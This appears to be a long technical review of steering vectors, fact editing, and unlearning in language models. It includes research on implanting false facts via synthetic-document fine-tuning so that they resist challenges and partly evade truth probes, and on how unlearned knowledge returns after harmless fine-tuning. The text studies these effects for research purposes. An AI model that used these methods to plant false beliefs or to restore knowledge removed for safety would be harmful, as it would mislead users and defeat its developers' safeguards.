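*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how well steering transfers between phrasings of a task. It used function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf built each one by averaging the last token's activation over prompts with worked examples of the task, then subtracting the average for prompts without examples.

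Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, with eight templates for each. Two of the antonym templates were "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task, and repeated this on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The table shows average accuracy on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

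| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| English word to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Country's capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |

Nine tasks worked well enough on this model to include in the comparison, and eight of them lost less than 10 points or improved. The exception was translation into Spanish, which lost almost 18 points. Nadaf traced most of that loss to a few templates that had produced weak vectors.

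Across the six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy on the others (0.80 to 0.93). The style of the template made no measurable difference, so a vector built from a question worked about as well on function notation as on another question. If a vector fails on a new phrasing, a developer should first check how well it worked on the original one.

This was a fairly easy test of rewording, however, because every template named the task in some way. When a prompt already includes a request for an antonym, the vector may only strengthen the model's response to that request. Steering also worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without examples. As in the semantic hub experiments, the reported accuracies are for the best settings. A harder test would fix the layer and strength in advance and include templates that only imply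 the task.

Nadaf found that comparing the vectors from two phrasings can't replace the steering test. Once the analysis accounted for differences between tasks, the cosine similarity of two vectors explained at most about 1 percentage point more of the variation in transfer. When Nadaf applied the logit lens, even vectors with over 90% accuracy mostly pointed toward unrelated tokens. The vectors seem to encode which operation to perform rather than which answer to give.

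Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran a more demanding test with code. Their prompts described a function and a programming language, then ended with text that was the same in every prompt. Once the model had read the prompt, the researchers usually blocked its access to the description, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the shared text. They then edited this stored state. To change the function, they used

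function edit = average over other languages of (state for new function − state for old function)

The two states in each difference come from the same programming language, so the language's contribution should cancel, as a shared cue does in a steering vector. For example, an edit built from languages other than Java could turn a request to sum a number's digits in Java into a request to multiply them. In three recent language models and one recurrent model, edits built from other languages were generally almost as effective as edits built from the target language.

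In the main experiments, the prompts used to create the edit described the function in exactly the same words as the prompt that received it. When the wording differed, most edits still worked, but the success rate fell, especially for edits from the target language. Averaging over several phrasings appeared to reduce this drop.

Another experiment changed the wording, the programming language and the underlying function at once. The researchers estimated edits such as "square the result" from some functions and applied them to others. An edit counted as successful only if the generated program passed a set of tests.

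| Model | Successful edits out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 |

Averaged edits beat edits from a single example in every model, and none of the random or mismatched edits succeeded. The averages covered different functions and languages as well as phrasings, so the improvement can't be credited to varied wording alone. In 48 of the 49 failures with RWKV-7, the program visibly included the intended change but implemented it incorrectly. Counting only correct programs would have made these edits appear to have no effect.

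Averaging can also remove useful information. When Christensen and colleagues used a single Haskell example to make a model write iterative Java code, the model produced valid Java in a style typical of Haskell. Averaging over many languages would dilute that style. But edits that switched between iteration and recursion worked better when they came from the target language than from an average of others, probably because the natural way to iterate depends on the language. A developer should therefore average only over differences that the intervention should ignore.

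Whether an edit works also depends on where it is made. On Mistral-Small-3.2, editing the state at the shared text mostly failed. The model may store the same information elsewhere, so a failure at one location doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of the content.

### When a direction follows the wrong meaning

A steering vector can work on every rewording and still represent the wrong property, just as a probe meant to detect honesty can detect compliance instead. Averaging over phrasings doesn't separate two aspects of meaning that occur together, because both stay the same when the wording changes.

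Logical validity and plausibility are a well-studied example. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. "All apples are edible fruits, and all apples are fruits, so all edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. People and language models both tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions, a tendency psychologists call a content effect.

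Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge arguments of this kind. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it had to answer without reasoning step by step.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers measured the content effect as the average advantage when plausibility points to the right answer:

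content effect = ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

They then built a validity direction from the difference between the model's average activations when it answered "valid" and when it answered "invalid". They built a plausibility direction the same way, from the model's judgments of whether single statements were true. In late layers, steering with either direction could reverse nearly all of the corresponding judgments. The two directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. The validity direction was much less similar to directions for harmlessness and for whether one category contains another.

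Adding the plausibility direction could change the model's judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction could change its judgments of plausibility. Part of the overlap between the two directions may come from the form of the answers, because "valid" and "true" both express approval of a statement, while the answers in the control tasks don't. A control task with unrelated yes-or-no questions would help rule this out. Still, models and prompts with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects, as one would expect if the overlap contributes to the errors.

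To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task and added the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so steering distributed the errors more evenly without removing many of them. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. When the models reasoned step by step, Qwen2.5-32B reached 94.6% and Qwen3-14B reached 96.7%. Steering was therefore as accurate as reasoning in Qwen3-14B but much less accurate in Qwen2.5-32B.

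*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows why a fixed vector can fail. The researchers built a vector from the difference between activations that led to correct and incorrect judgments. It improved most of the models they tested, but no fixed strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the vector improved accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones, so either choice tended to trade one kind of error for the other.

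To solve this, the researchers' method, K-CAST, chooses the sign separately for each argument. It stores the activations of training arguments, each labeled valid or invalid. For a new argument, it finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity. If most of them come from valid arguments, it subtracts the vector, and otherwise it adds it. A simpler method, CAST, compares the new activation with one average for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments.

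| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |

These content effects aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Valentino and colleagues calculated them differently. The large difference between the two methods suggests that a single average had hidden useful differences among valid arguments, which come in many logical forms. On Qwen2.5 3B, K-CAST left accuracy unchanged and reduced the content effect only from 7.1 to 5.2, while CAST did slightly better on both measures.

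K-CAST may succeed without making the model reason better. Its majority vote is a validity classifier learned from labelled examples, and the vector then pushes the model toward the classifier's answer. The right baseline is therefore the classifier's accuracy. If that is also about 93%, the steering does little more than deliver the classifier's answer. The same concern applies to any conditional intervention, such as a refusal direction that a separate classifier switches on.

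The fixed vector also remained effective overall on Llama 3.2 1B when the researchers reworded the instructions, though results varied somewhat. They did not reword the arguments, which kept standard forms such as "All A are B". Tests on other reasoning tasks were less favourable for some models, and showed damage to Gemma 2 9B that testing only reworded instructions would have missed. Steering reduced Gemma's accuracy from 62.2% to 52.2% on a set of longer deductions, and from 92.0% to 85.6% on problems where strict logic conflicts with factual knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B gained about 3 points on the deductions and lost no accuracy on the problems with conflicting facts.

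## Editing a fact so that the change follows its meaning

A steering vector normally affects every text that the model processes, while a fact edit should affect only prompts about one fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an influential early editor, ties each edit to a vector computed from the subject's name. Its formula shows how a single edit can fail on some prompts about the fact and also affect prompts about other facts.

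### How one edit spreads

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They viewed the second half of an MLP as a memory. The first half turns a token's vector into a key vector, k. The second half, a matrix W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the running sum. To edit a fact, ROME takes the key k* for the subject's name, finds a value v* that leads the model to give the new answer, and changes W so that k* produces v*.

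The change should disturb other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ, which is large in directions that many keys share. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. The update then follows in three steps.

1. Call the change to the matrix Δ. The edit requires (W + Δ)k* = v*, so Δk* = v* − Wk*.
2. The total squared disturbance to ordinary keys is the sum of the squared entries of ΔK, which equals trace(ΔCΔᵀ). Minimising it under the condition in step 1 gives ΔC = λk*ᵀ for some column vector λ, so Δ = λk*ᵀC⁻¹.
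3. Multiplying by k* gives λ × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v* − Wk*, which determines λ.

The update is therefore

Δ = (v* − Wk*) × k*ᵀC⁻¹ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For any other key k, the value changes by Δk:

change at k = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term v* − Wk* is the full change at k*. Everything after it is a single number, the fraction of that change that any other key receives.

Suppose C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length. The fraction is then the cosine similarity between k and k*. The cosines in this example are invented.

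| Prompt | Cosine with k* | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 1.0 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 40% |
| Lexical distractor | 0.7 | 70% |

If the model switches to the new answer once it receives half of the change, the paraphrase keeps the old answer (a miss) and the distractor switches (spillover). A stronger edit doesn't fix this, because the distractor always receives 1.75 times as much of the change as the paraphrase. Later layers also use the rest of the prompt, so real prompts may switch at different points.

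Using the real C instead of the identity helps when two keys overlap in a direction that is common among ordinary keys. If k* is (1, 1) and a distractor's key is (1, 0), the distractor receives half of the change when C is the identity. If the sum of squares of ordinary keys is nine times as large in the first direction as in the second, the fraction falls to (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 1), or 10%. But C contains no information about whether two prompts share a direction because they mean the same thing or merely because they use the same words.

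Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same fraction and call an edit lossless if the fraction is zero for every other key. They measured it in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found overlap between facts at every layer. Most fractions were close to zero, and larger models had less overlap. Low overlap helps keep an edit from changing unrelated facts, but an edit can reach a rewording with a different key only through overlap, so a lossless edit would miss every such rewording.

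### Why the edit uses the end of the name

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to read the key. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Edits at other tokens generalised less well or affected more unrelated facts.

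This choice has a large effect on how the edit handles rewording. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the key can change with the words before the name but not with those after it. To allow for this, ROME averages the key over about 50 short random texts placed before the name. The formula then predicts different results for different prompts about Mira Tolland.

| Prompt | Key at the end of the subject | Expected share of the change |
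|---|---|---|
| "Mira Tolland travaille pour" | Same as in "Mira Tolland works for" | Same as for the training wording |
| "The company that employs Mira Tolland is" | Depends on the earlier words | Probably most of it |
| "Mira Tolland was born in" | Same as in "Mira Tolland works for" | Same as for the training wording, though the fact is different |
| "Joren Tolland works for" | May be similar, since the surname is the same | Possibly part of it |
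| "This year's optics medallist works for" | Key for "medallist", not for "Tolland" | Probably little, even if Mira Tolland won the medal |

An edit that still works when the prompt is translated can therefore fail when the prompt refers to the subject by a description. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edited model that answers correctly about "the president of the U.S." but not about "the U.S. leader".

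The birthplace prompt shows the opposite problem. The key identifies Mira Tolland but not which fact about her the prompt is meant to elicit, so v* has to change her employer without changing anything else. ROME finds v* by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "Mira Tolland is a". That penalty helps preserve a general description of her, but not directly her birthplace.

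Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found a related failure when they edited several facts about one subject. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME, two edits to the same subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the edits concerned different subjects. The formula explains this because, when the keys are identical, the second edit completely replaces the first edit's value, and the first fact survives only if the new value happens to preserve it. CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, so this failure rarely affects its scores. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark with 4.9 facts per subject.

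Moving the key to the end of the question would let it include the relation as well as the subject, but would also make it depend on the question's whole wording. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei et al., 2024) tested this.

| Editor and position of the key | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, end of the subject | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME, end of the question | 44.1% | 23.6% |
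| MEMIT, end of the subject | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT, end of the question | 37.6% | 27.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply even on the original question, so wording isn't the only difficulty. Both methods also need a developer or a tool to find the subject in each fact, which is easy for a statement about one person's employer but much harder for a news article.

ROME's scores looked much better on CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues introduced with it. Edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on 96.4% of paraphrases, and 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects still favoured the original answer, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. But an edit counted as successful if it only made the new answer more probable than the old one, and each test followed a single edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing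 the answer to "Mira Tolland works for" does not change the answer to "The best-known engineer at Halden Optics is", because the subject of the second prompt is the company.

### Many edits in one model

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the edits over several layers. If K_E and V_E contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ contains keys that the edit should leave alone, it chooses the new matrix Ŵ that minimises

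‖ŴK_E − V_E‖² + λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖²

The constant λ controls how strongly the update is penalized for changing the values of the protected keys. AlphaEdit, a refinement from 2025, prevents such changes entirely. It takes the update from an editor such as MEMIT and removes any part that would act on the protected keys, so that ΔK₀ = 0 and their values stay the same. Keys that are not linear combinations of protected keys have no such guarantee. Protecting more keys also leaves fewer directions for the edit, and if they spanned every direction, the update would be zero.

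Rizwan and colleagues tested how well this works with 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B. For each edit, they wrote two kinds of prompt about other subjects. One kind reused the edit's wording with a different subject, as in "Joren Tolland works for". The other kind asked for the same fact in words chosen to avoid the edit's wording. The two kinds differ only in wording, as in the matched design for measuring representations.

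| Effect of the edits on unrelated prompts | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of probability that moved among the top candidates | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| An edited answer was among the 50 likeliest tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Similar wording made the disturbance worse on every measure, but most of the disturbance wasn't due to wording. The difference of 7.3 points is only about 13% of the changes on the similarly worded prompts. Even on unrelated prompts with different wording, the top answer changed about half the time.

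Accumulated interference is a likely cause of the rest. In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, each edit slightly disturbs every overlapping key, and these disturbances add up over thousands of edits. Repeating the comparison after a single edit would show how much of the damage depends on the number of edits. Some of the 7.3 points may also come from the rewriting itself, because awkward rewrites could favour different tokens or make the model less confident in its top answer, which makes that answer easier to change. A developer should test an edited model on unrelated prompts of both kinds, because testing only on lexical distractors could make mostly general damage look like an effect of shared words.

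### Making an edit survive its context

Text before a prompt can bring back the old answer, even when the prompt itself isn't reworded. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) edit a model to complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon" instead of "Apple". They then put the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before the prompt. The edited model attends strongly to "iPhone", and "Apple" becomes more likely in the later layers.

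To measure this, they built a dataset called CHED by adding sentences to CounterFact prompts. Some sentences contain the old answer, and others contain a word connected to it in Wikidata. They also developed an editor, CoRE, that changes how MEMIT finds the new value. MEMIT optimises the value over texts that start with common words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE instead uses texts that contain the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and penalises the squared distances between the model's hidden states after different texts. This encourages a change that works the same way in every context. The table gives results for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

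| Test | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Context with a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Context with the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 73.2% | 79.7% |
| Unrelated facts | 34.7% | 34.8% |

An edit counted as successful only if the model's generated text, up to 50 tokens long, included the new answer and never mentioned the old one. This test is stricter than ROME's comparison of two probabilities. It is perhaps too strict when the context contains the old answer, since a model might reasonably refer to it.

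CoRE reduced misses but barely reduced spillover. The unedited model scored 48.1% on unrelated facts, and both editors lost more than a quarter of that score. CoRE's small effect on spillover makes sense because its additions concern the new value and its use across contexts, and don't make the keys of other subjects less similar to k*.

Words related to the old answer caused much of the difficulty. In a separate test with a shorter output, MEMIT succeeded 92.4% of the time after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences containing related words. When the related sentences came from the user in a chat, MEMIT's success rate fell to 73.9%, while CoRE's was 84.9%. Developers who plan to use an edited model in conversations should therefore test it there.

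### Learning where an edit applies

Other editing methods don't change the model's weights. They store each edit separately, compare every new prompt with the stored edits, and apply an edit only if the prompt is close enough to it. Whether an edit follows meaning then depends on the comparison, which fails when a distractor is closer to the stored edit than a paraphrase is, as in the triplet test.

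Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, tried to fix the comparison itself. Their editor, PENME, adds a small network that projects the activations from an early layer into a new space. The researchers trained this network on pairs of prompts with two losses:

loss for an edit and its paraphrase = ½ × distance²

loss for an edit and any other prompt = ½ × max(0, m − distance)²

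The paraphrase loss pulls rewordings toward the edit. The other loss pushes distractors and unrelated edits away from the edit until they are at least a distance m from it. With m = 1, a distractor at distance 0.3 has a loss of ½ × (1 − 0.3)² = 0.245, while one at distance 1.2 has no loss.

After training, PENME stores each fact's projected edit prompt, new answer and distance threshold. The threshold is the distance from the edit prompt to its farthest training paraphrase, plus a small margin for new paraphrases. When a prompt falls within the threshold of its nearest stored edit, PENME returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers normally.

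On 500 held-out examples, the projection reduced how often the distractor was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was, from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% for GPT-2 XL and from 11% to 0% for Llama-2-7b. The improvement also held on 2,000 edits from CounterFact. The table compares PENME on Llama-2-7b with GRACE, an earlier editor that uses the model's original activations and a very small threshold.

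| Editor | New answer on paraphrases | Same answer on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| PENME | 90.6% | 86.9% |
| PENME, projection trained on other facts | 81.8% | 87.1% |

The last row matters most to someone who adds edits one at a time, because retraining the projection for each new fact would be inconvenient. The drop was modest on CounterFact, but the projection transferred less well to zsRE, a dataset of questions. Trained on CounterFact, it scored 79.2% on zsRE's paraphrases and 71.6% on its unrelated prompts, compared with 96.6% and 98.7% when trained on zsRE.

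As with embedding models, good results on CounterFact may only show that the projection matches names. If so, it might return "Halden Optics" when someone asks where Mira Tolland was born. A better training set would include other questions about the same subject and descriptions that don't name the subject.

PENME also returns a fixed answer, which is of little use if the prompt asks for a letter to Mira Tolland's employer, so for longer text it puts the retrieved fact into the prompt instead. Fu and colleagues' system, CoT2Edit, trains the model to use facts supplied this way. It stores facts as text, retrieves the one most similar to the question, and has the model reason step by step from it to an answer. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the required format. With 20,000 to 30,000 stored facts, the system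 scored 89% on rephrased questions and 93% on questions about neighbouring facts.

Reasoning can connect the fact to a question that never states the relation, such as the one about the badge. It can also let the model ignore a retrieved fact that doesn't apply. But the system still finds facts by embedding similarity, so a distractor can retrieve the wrong fact, and a description such as "this year's optics medallist" may not retrieve the right one. Better reasoning can't supply a fact that wasn't retrieved, so a developer should measure retrieval separately.

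### Whether the model treats the fact as true

A model can repeat a new fact in many wordings without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

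One set of tests measured whether the model used the fact in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another set measured whether the model abandoned the fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used truth probes to test whether the model represented the implanted fact like a true statement.

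They compared three methods. The first was prompting, using the most effective of 20 system prompts written to make the fact convincing. The second was AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

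Prompting led the model to use the facts in related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. With synthetic documents, the model usually used the facts in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Asking a Qwen model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on facts implanted this way.

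The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A developer who tested only with physics problems would have missed this. The method is likely to work better for an ordinary correction, such as a person's new employer, because little else in the model's knowledge contradicts it.

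A standard truth probe classified most facts implanted by prompting as true, even though those facts did not hold up when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a fact is deeply implanted. The researchers then built a stricter test with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts in a smaller Llama model. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. These probes classified most of the implanted false facts as false, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

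Part of that success may come from wording. Words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and one of the probe's features responded to how normal a statement seemed. Documents that present the fact without surprise would remove this cue.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is also not entirely direct, because AlphaEdit changes short associations between a subject and an answer, while each implanted fact was a story several paragraphs long. The researchers had to divide each story into single statements, some with long subjects that made the keys noisy. AlphaEdit may do better on a single association such as Mira Tolland's employer. Giving it more rewrites of each statement did not consistently help. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the key stays the same if a rewrite changes only the words after the subject.

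### Why varied documents work better than paraphrases

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the documents worked because they repeated the fact in many wordings. They kept the total at 40,000 texts and varied how many different prompts generated them, from a set in which every text paraphrased the original story to a set generated from many prompts for different kinds of document.

More varied documents made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but they greatly improved results on tests of related tasks and indirect consequences. Paraphrases were evidently enough to teach the model to state the fact in new words, but not to use it widely. This is probably because a paraphrase repeats the same claims, while a recipe, a safety manual and an equipment catalogue each connect the oven temperature to something different.

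Training on 40,000 versions of "Mira Tolland works for Halden Optics" would probably help the model with the paraphrase and the translation. To answer the badge question, the model needs texts in which her employer affects something else, such as a visitor log, a conference programme or an expenses form. These texts should also include her colleagues and their employers, so that the model doesn't learn to associate everyone in them with Halden Optics.

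In other experiments, making the documents more consistent with the story and more direct about the fact helped a good deal, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones made no clear difference. The new fact usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible facts took more documents.

Fine-tuning on so much text about one fact causes a different kind of spillover, in which the model brings up the subject without being asked about it. One model had learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When someone asked it what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned the drug. That question shares almost no words with the fact, so lexical distractors alone might not reveal the problem. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training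 data reduced the spillover. Starting each document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that tag. Even with both measures, the fine-tuned models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

The researchers spent about $80 per fact to generate the documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, plus the cost of training. That is reasonable for a few facts with many consequences but expensive for thousands of small corrections. If users will mostly ask about the corrected facts directly, a stored edit is cheaper and easier to remove, as long as its trigger also responds to descriptions of the subject and the edit doesn't affect other questions about the same subject.

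## Removing knowledge in every wording and language

An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer wherever the fact matters, while a removal has to stop the model from giving the old answer to any question, including questions in languages the developer never considered. Most removal methods continue training the model on a forget set (examples of the knowledge to be removed), so the result depends heavily on how those examples are worded.

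### Training a model to forget

Ordinary training raises the probability of the answers in the training data. Gradient ascent, the simplest removal method, lowers it by minimising

loss = average log-probability of the forget set's answers

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of an answer, which has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the model after it has stopped giving the answer and damages its other abilities. Lizzo and Heck found in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) that gradient ascent reduced the standard score for general ability to zero in three multilingual models.

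Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, describe two refinements. Gradient difference adds a retain set, a collection of examples the model should still answer correctly:

loss = α₁ × average log-probability on the forget set − α₂ × average log-probability on the retain set

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term itself. If p is the model's current probability for a forget answer and p₀ is its probability before removal, then

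NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

Differentiating this loss shows how it differs from gradient ascent. Each step still follows the gradient of log p, but multiplied by

weight = 2(p ÷ p₀)^β ÷ (1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore starts like gradient ascent and slows as the answer becomes improbable, which limits the damage.

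### How a template can absorb the loss

Both methods use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The loss does not mark which tokens contain the fact.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens of standard phrasing, such as "Mira Tolland's current employer is the company named", followed by two tokens for "Halden Optics". All twelve start with probabilities near 1. If training halves each of the first ten probabilities and leaves the last two unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth. NPO's weight is then about 0.002, so training has almost stopped. But whenever the model reaches "the company named", it will still continue with "Halden Optics".

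Writing the whole forget set in one template makes this outcome more likely. Every example contains the same template tokens, so the updates against those tokens add up, while each name appears in only a few examples.

### Harmless fine-tuning that brings names back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found this pattern when studying relearning, in which an unlearned model recovers removed facts after fine-tuning on other data. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama-2-7b that had learned all the pairs and removed its knowledge of ten authors with gradient ascent, NPO or a third method, SCRUB.

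Their target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two harmless sets and checked whether the removed names came back. To measure how closely each set resembled the target questions, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

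| Fine-tuning set | Example | Similarity to the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same authors, other questions | "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" | 0.23 |
| Other authors, same template | "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei…?" | 0.45 |

With all three methods, fine-tuning on the same-template questions about other people restored more names than fine-tuning on the questions about the removed authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-template questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the removed authors restored none, however long the fine-tuning lasted. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest, but fine-tuning on the same-template questions restored them completely.

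A model that had never been trained on the ten authors produced none of their names after fine-tuning on either set. The recovered names must therefore have survived the removal rather than come from the fine-tuning.

The questions about the removed authors contain their names, which makes the result more surprising. But those questions give a name and ask for a detail, while the target questions give details and ask for a name, and a model can learn one direction without the other, as with ROME's edits. The same-template set shares both the direction and the wording of the target questions, so a third set that asked for other authors' names in different words would help separate the effect of direction from that of wording.

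### Evidence from inside the model

In the first of three further measurements, Yoon and colleagues averaged the unlearned model's last-token representations over each set of questions and compared the averages. The target questions were much closer to the same-template questions than to the questions about the removed authors.

Second, they compared the gradients of the loss. A small training step of size η on harmless data changes the loss on the target answers by about

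change in target loss ≈ −η × (gradient on target answers · gradient on harmless data)

If the gradients for the harmless data and the target answers point the same way, training on the harmless data also makes the target answers more likely. The gradients from same-template questions were much better aligned with the target gradients, and training on sets with better alignment restored more names.

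Third, they divided each target answer into template tokens and keyword tokens. One answer in TOFU has 22 words, of which only the last three are the author's name. The measure is

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on keyword tokens

A ratio near 1 means the removal has suppressed the phrasing and the names about equally. During ordinary removal the ratio rose steadily, so the phrasing became improbable faster than the names did. Fine-tuning on the same template then made the phrasing probable again, followed by the names.

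A company that lets customers fine-tune its model might screen their data for the removed topic. That filter would let through questions about unrelated people, which did the most to restore the removed knowledge in these experiments.

### The earlier view that topic drives recovery

Before this study, researchers mostly explained relearning by the topic of the fine-tuning data. The BLUR benchmark had compared three kinds of data. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, these were passages about the character, general passages about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler text. Models recovered the most knowledge after training on the closest topic and the least after training on filler.

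Yoon and colleagues attribute this ordering largely to the test procedure. BLUR trained for one pass through each set, and the sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the score depended on when the test stopped. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the filler did about as well as the passages about him.

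That is good evidence against topic as the main cause, but weaker evidence for wording. The similarity scores in the Harry Potter test were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which are too close together to explain much. If filler text can bring back answers, some recovery probably happens because further training disturbs a fragile suppression, whatever the text is about. The main evidence for wording is the experiment with invented authors.

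### Rewording the forget set

If the unlearning loss acts mostly on a single shared template, the questions in the forget set should vary in structure. In a method they call syntactic diversification, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in varied structures and kept the versions that differed most from the original form. This lowered the average similarity between the same-template fine-tuning questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22.

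When removal used the varied questions, the loss ratio approached 1, so the names became unlikely along with the phrasing. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the original template restored none of the names. The removal also took fewer steps and did less damage.

| What the model should still know | Original forget set | Reworded forget set |
|---|---|---|
| The other invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |
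| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

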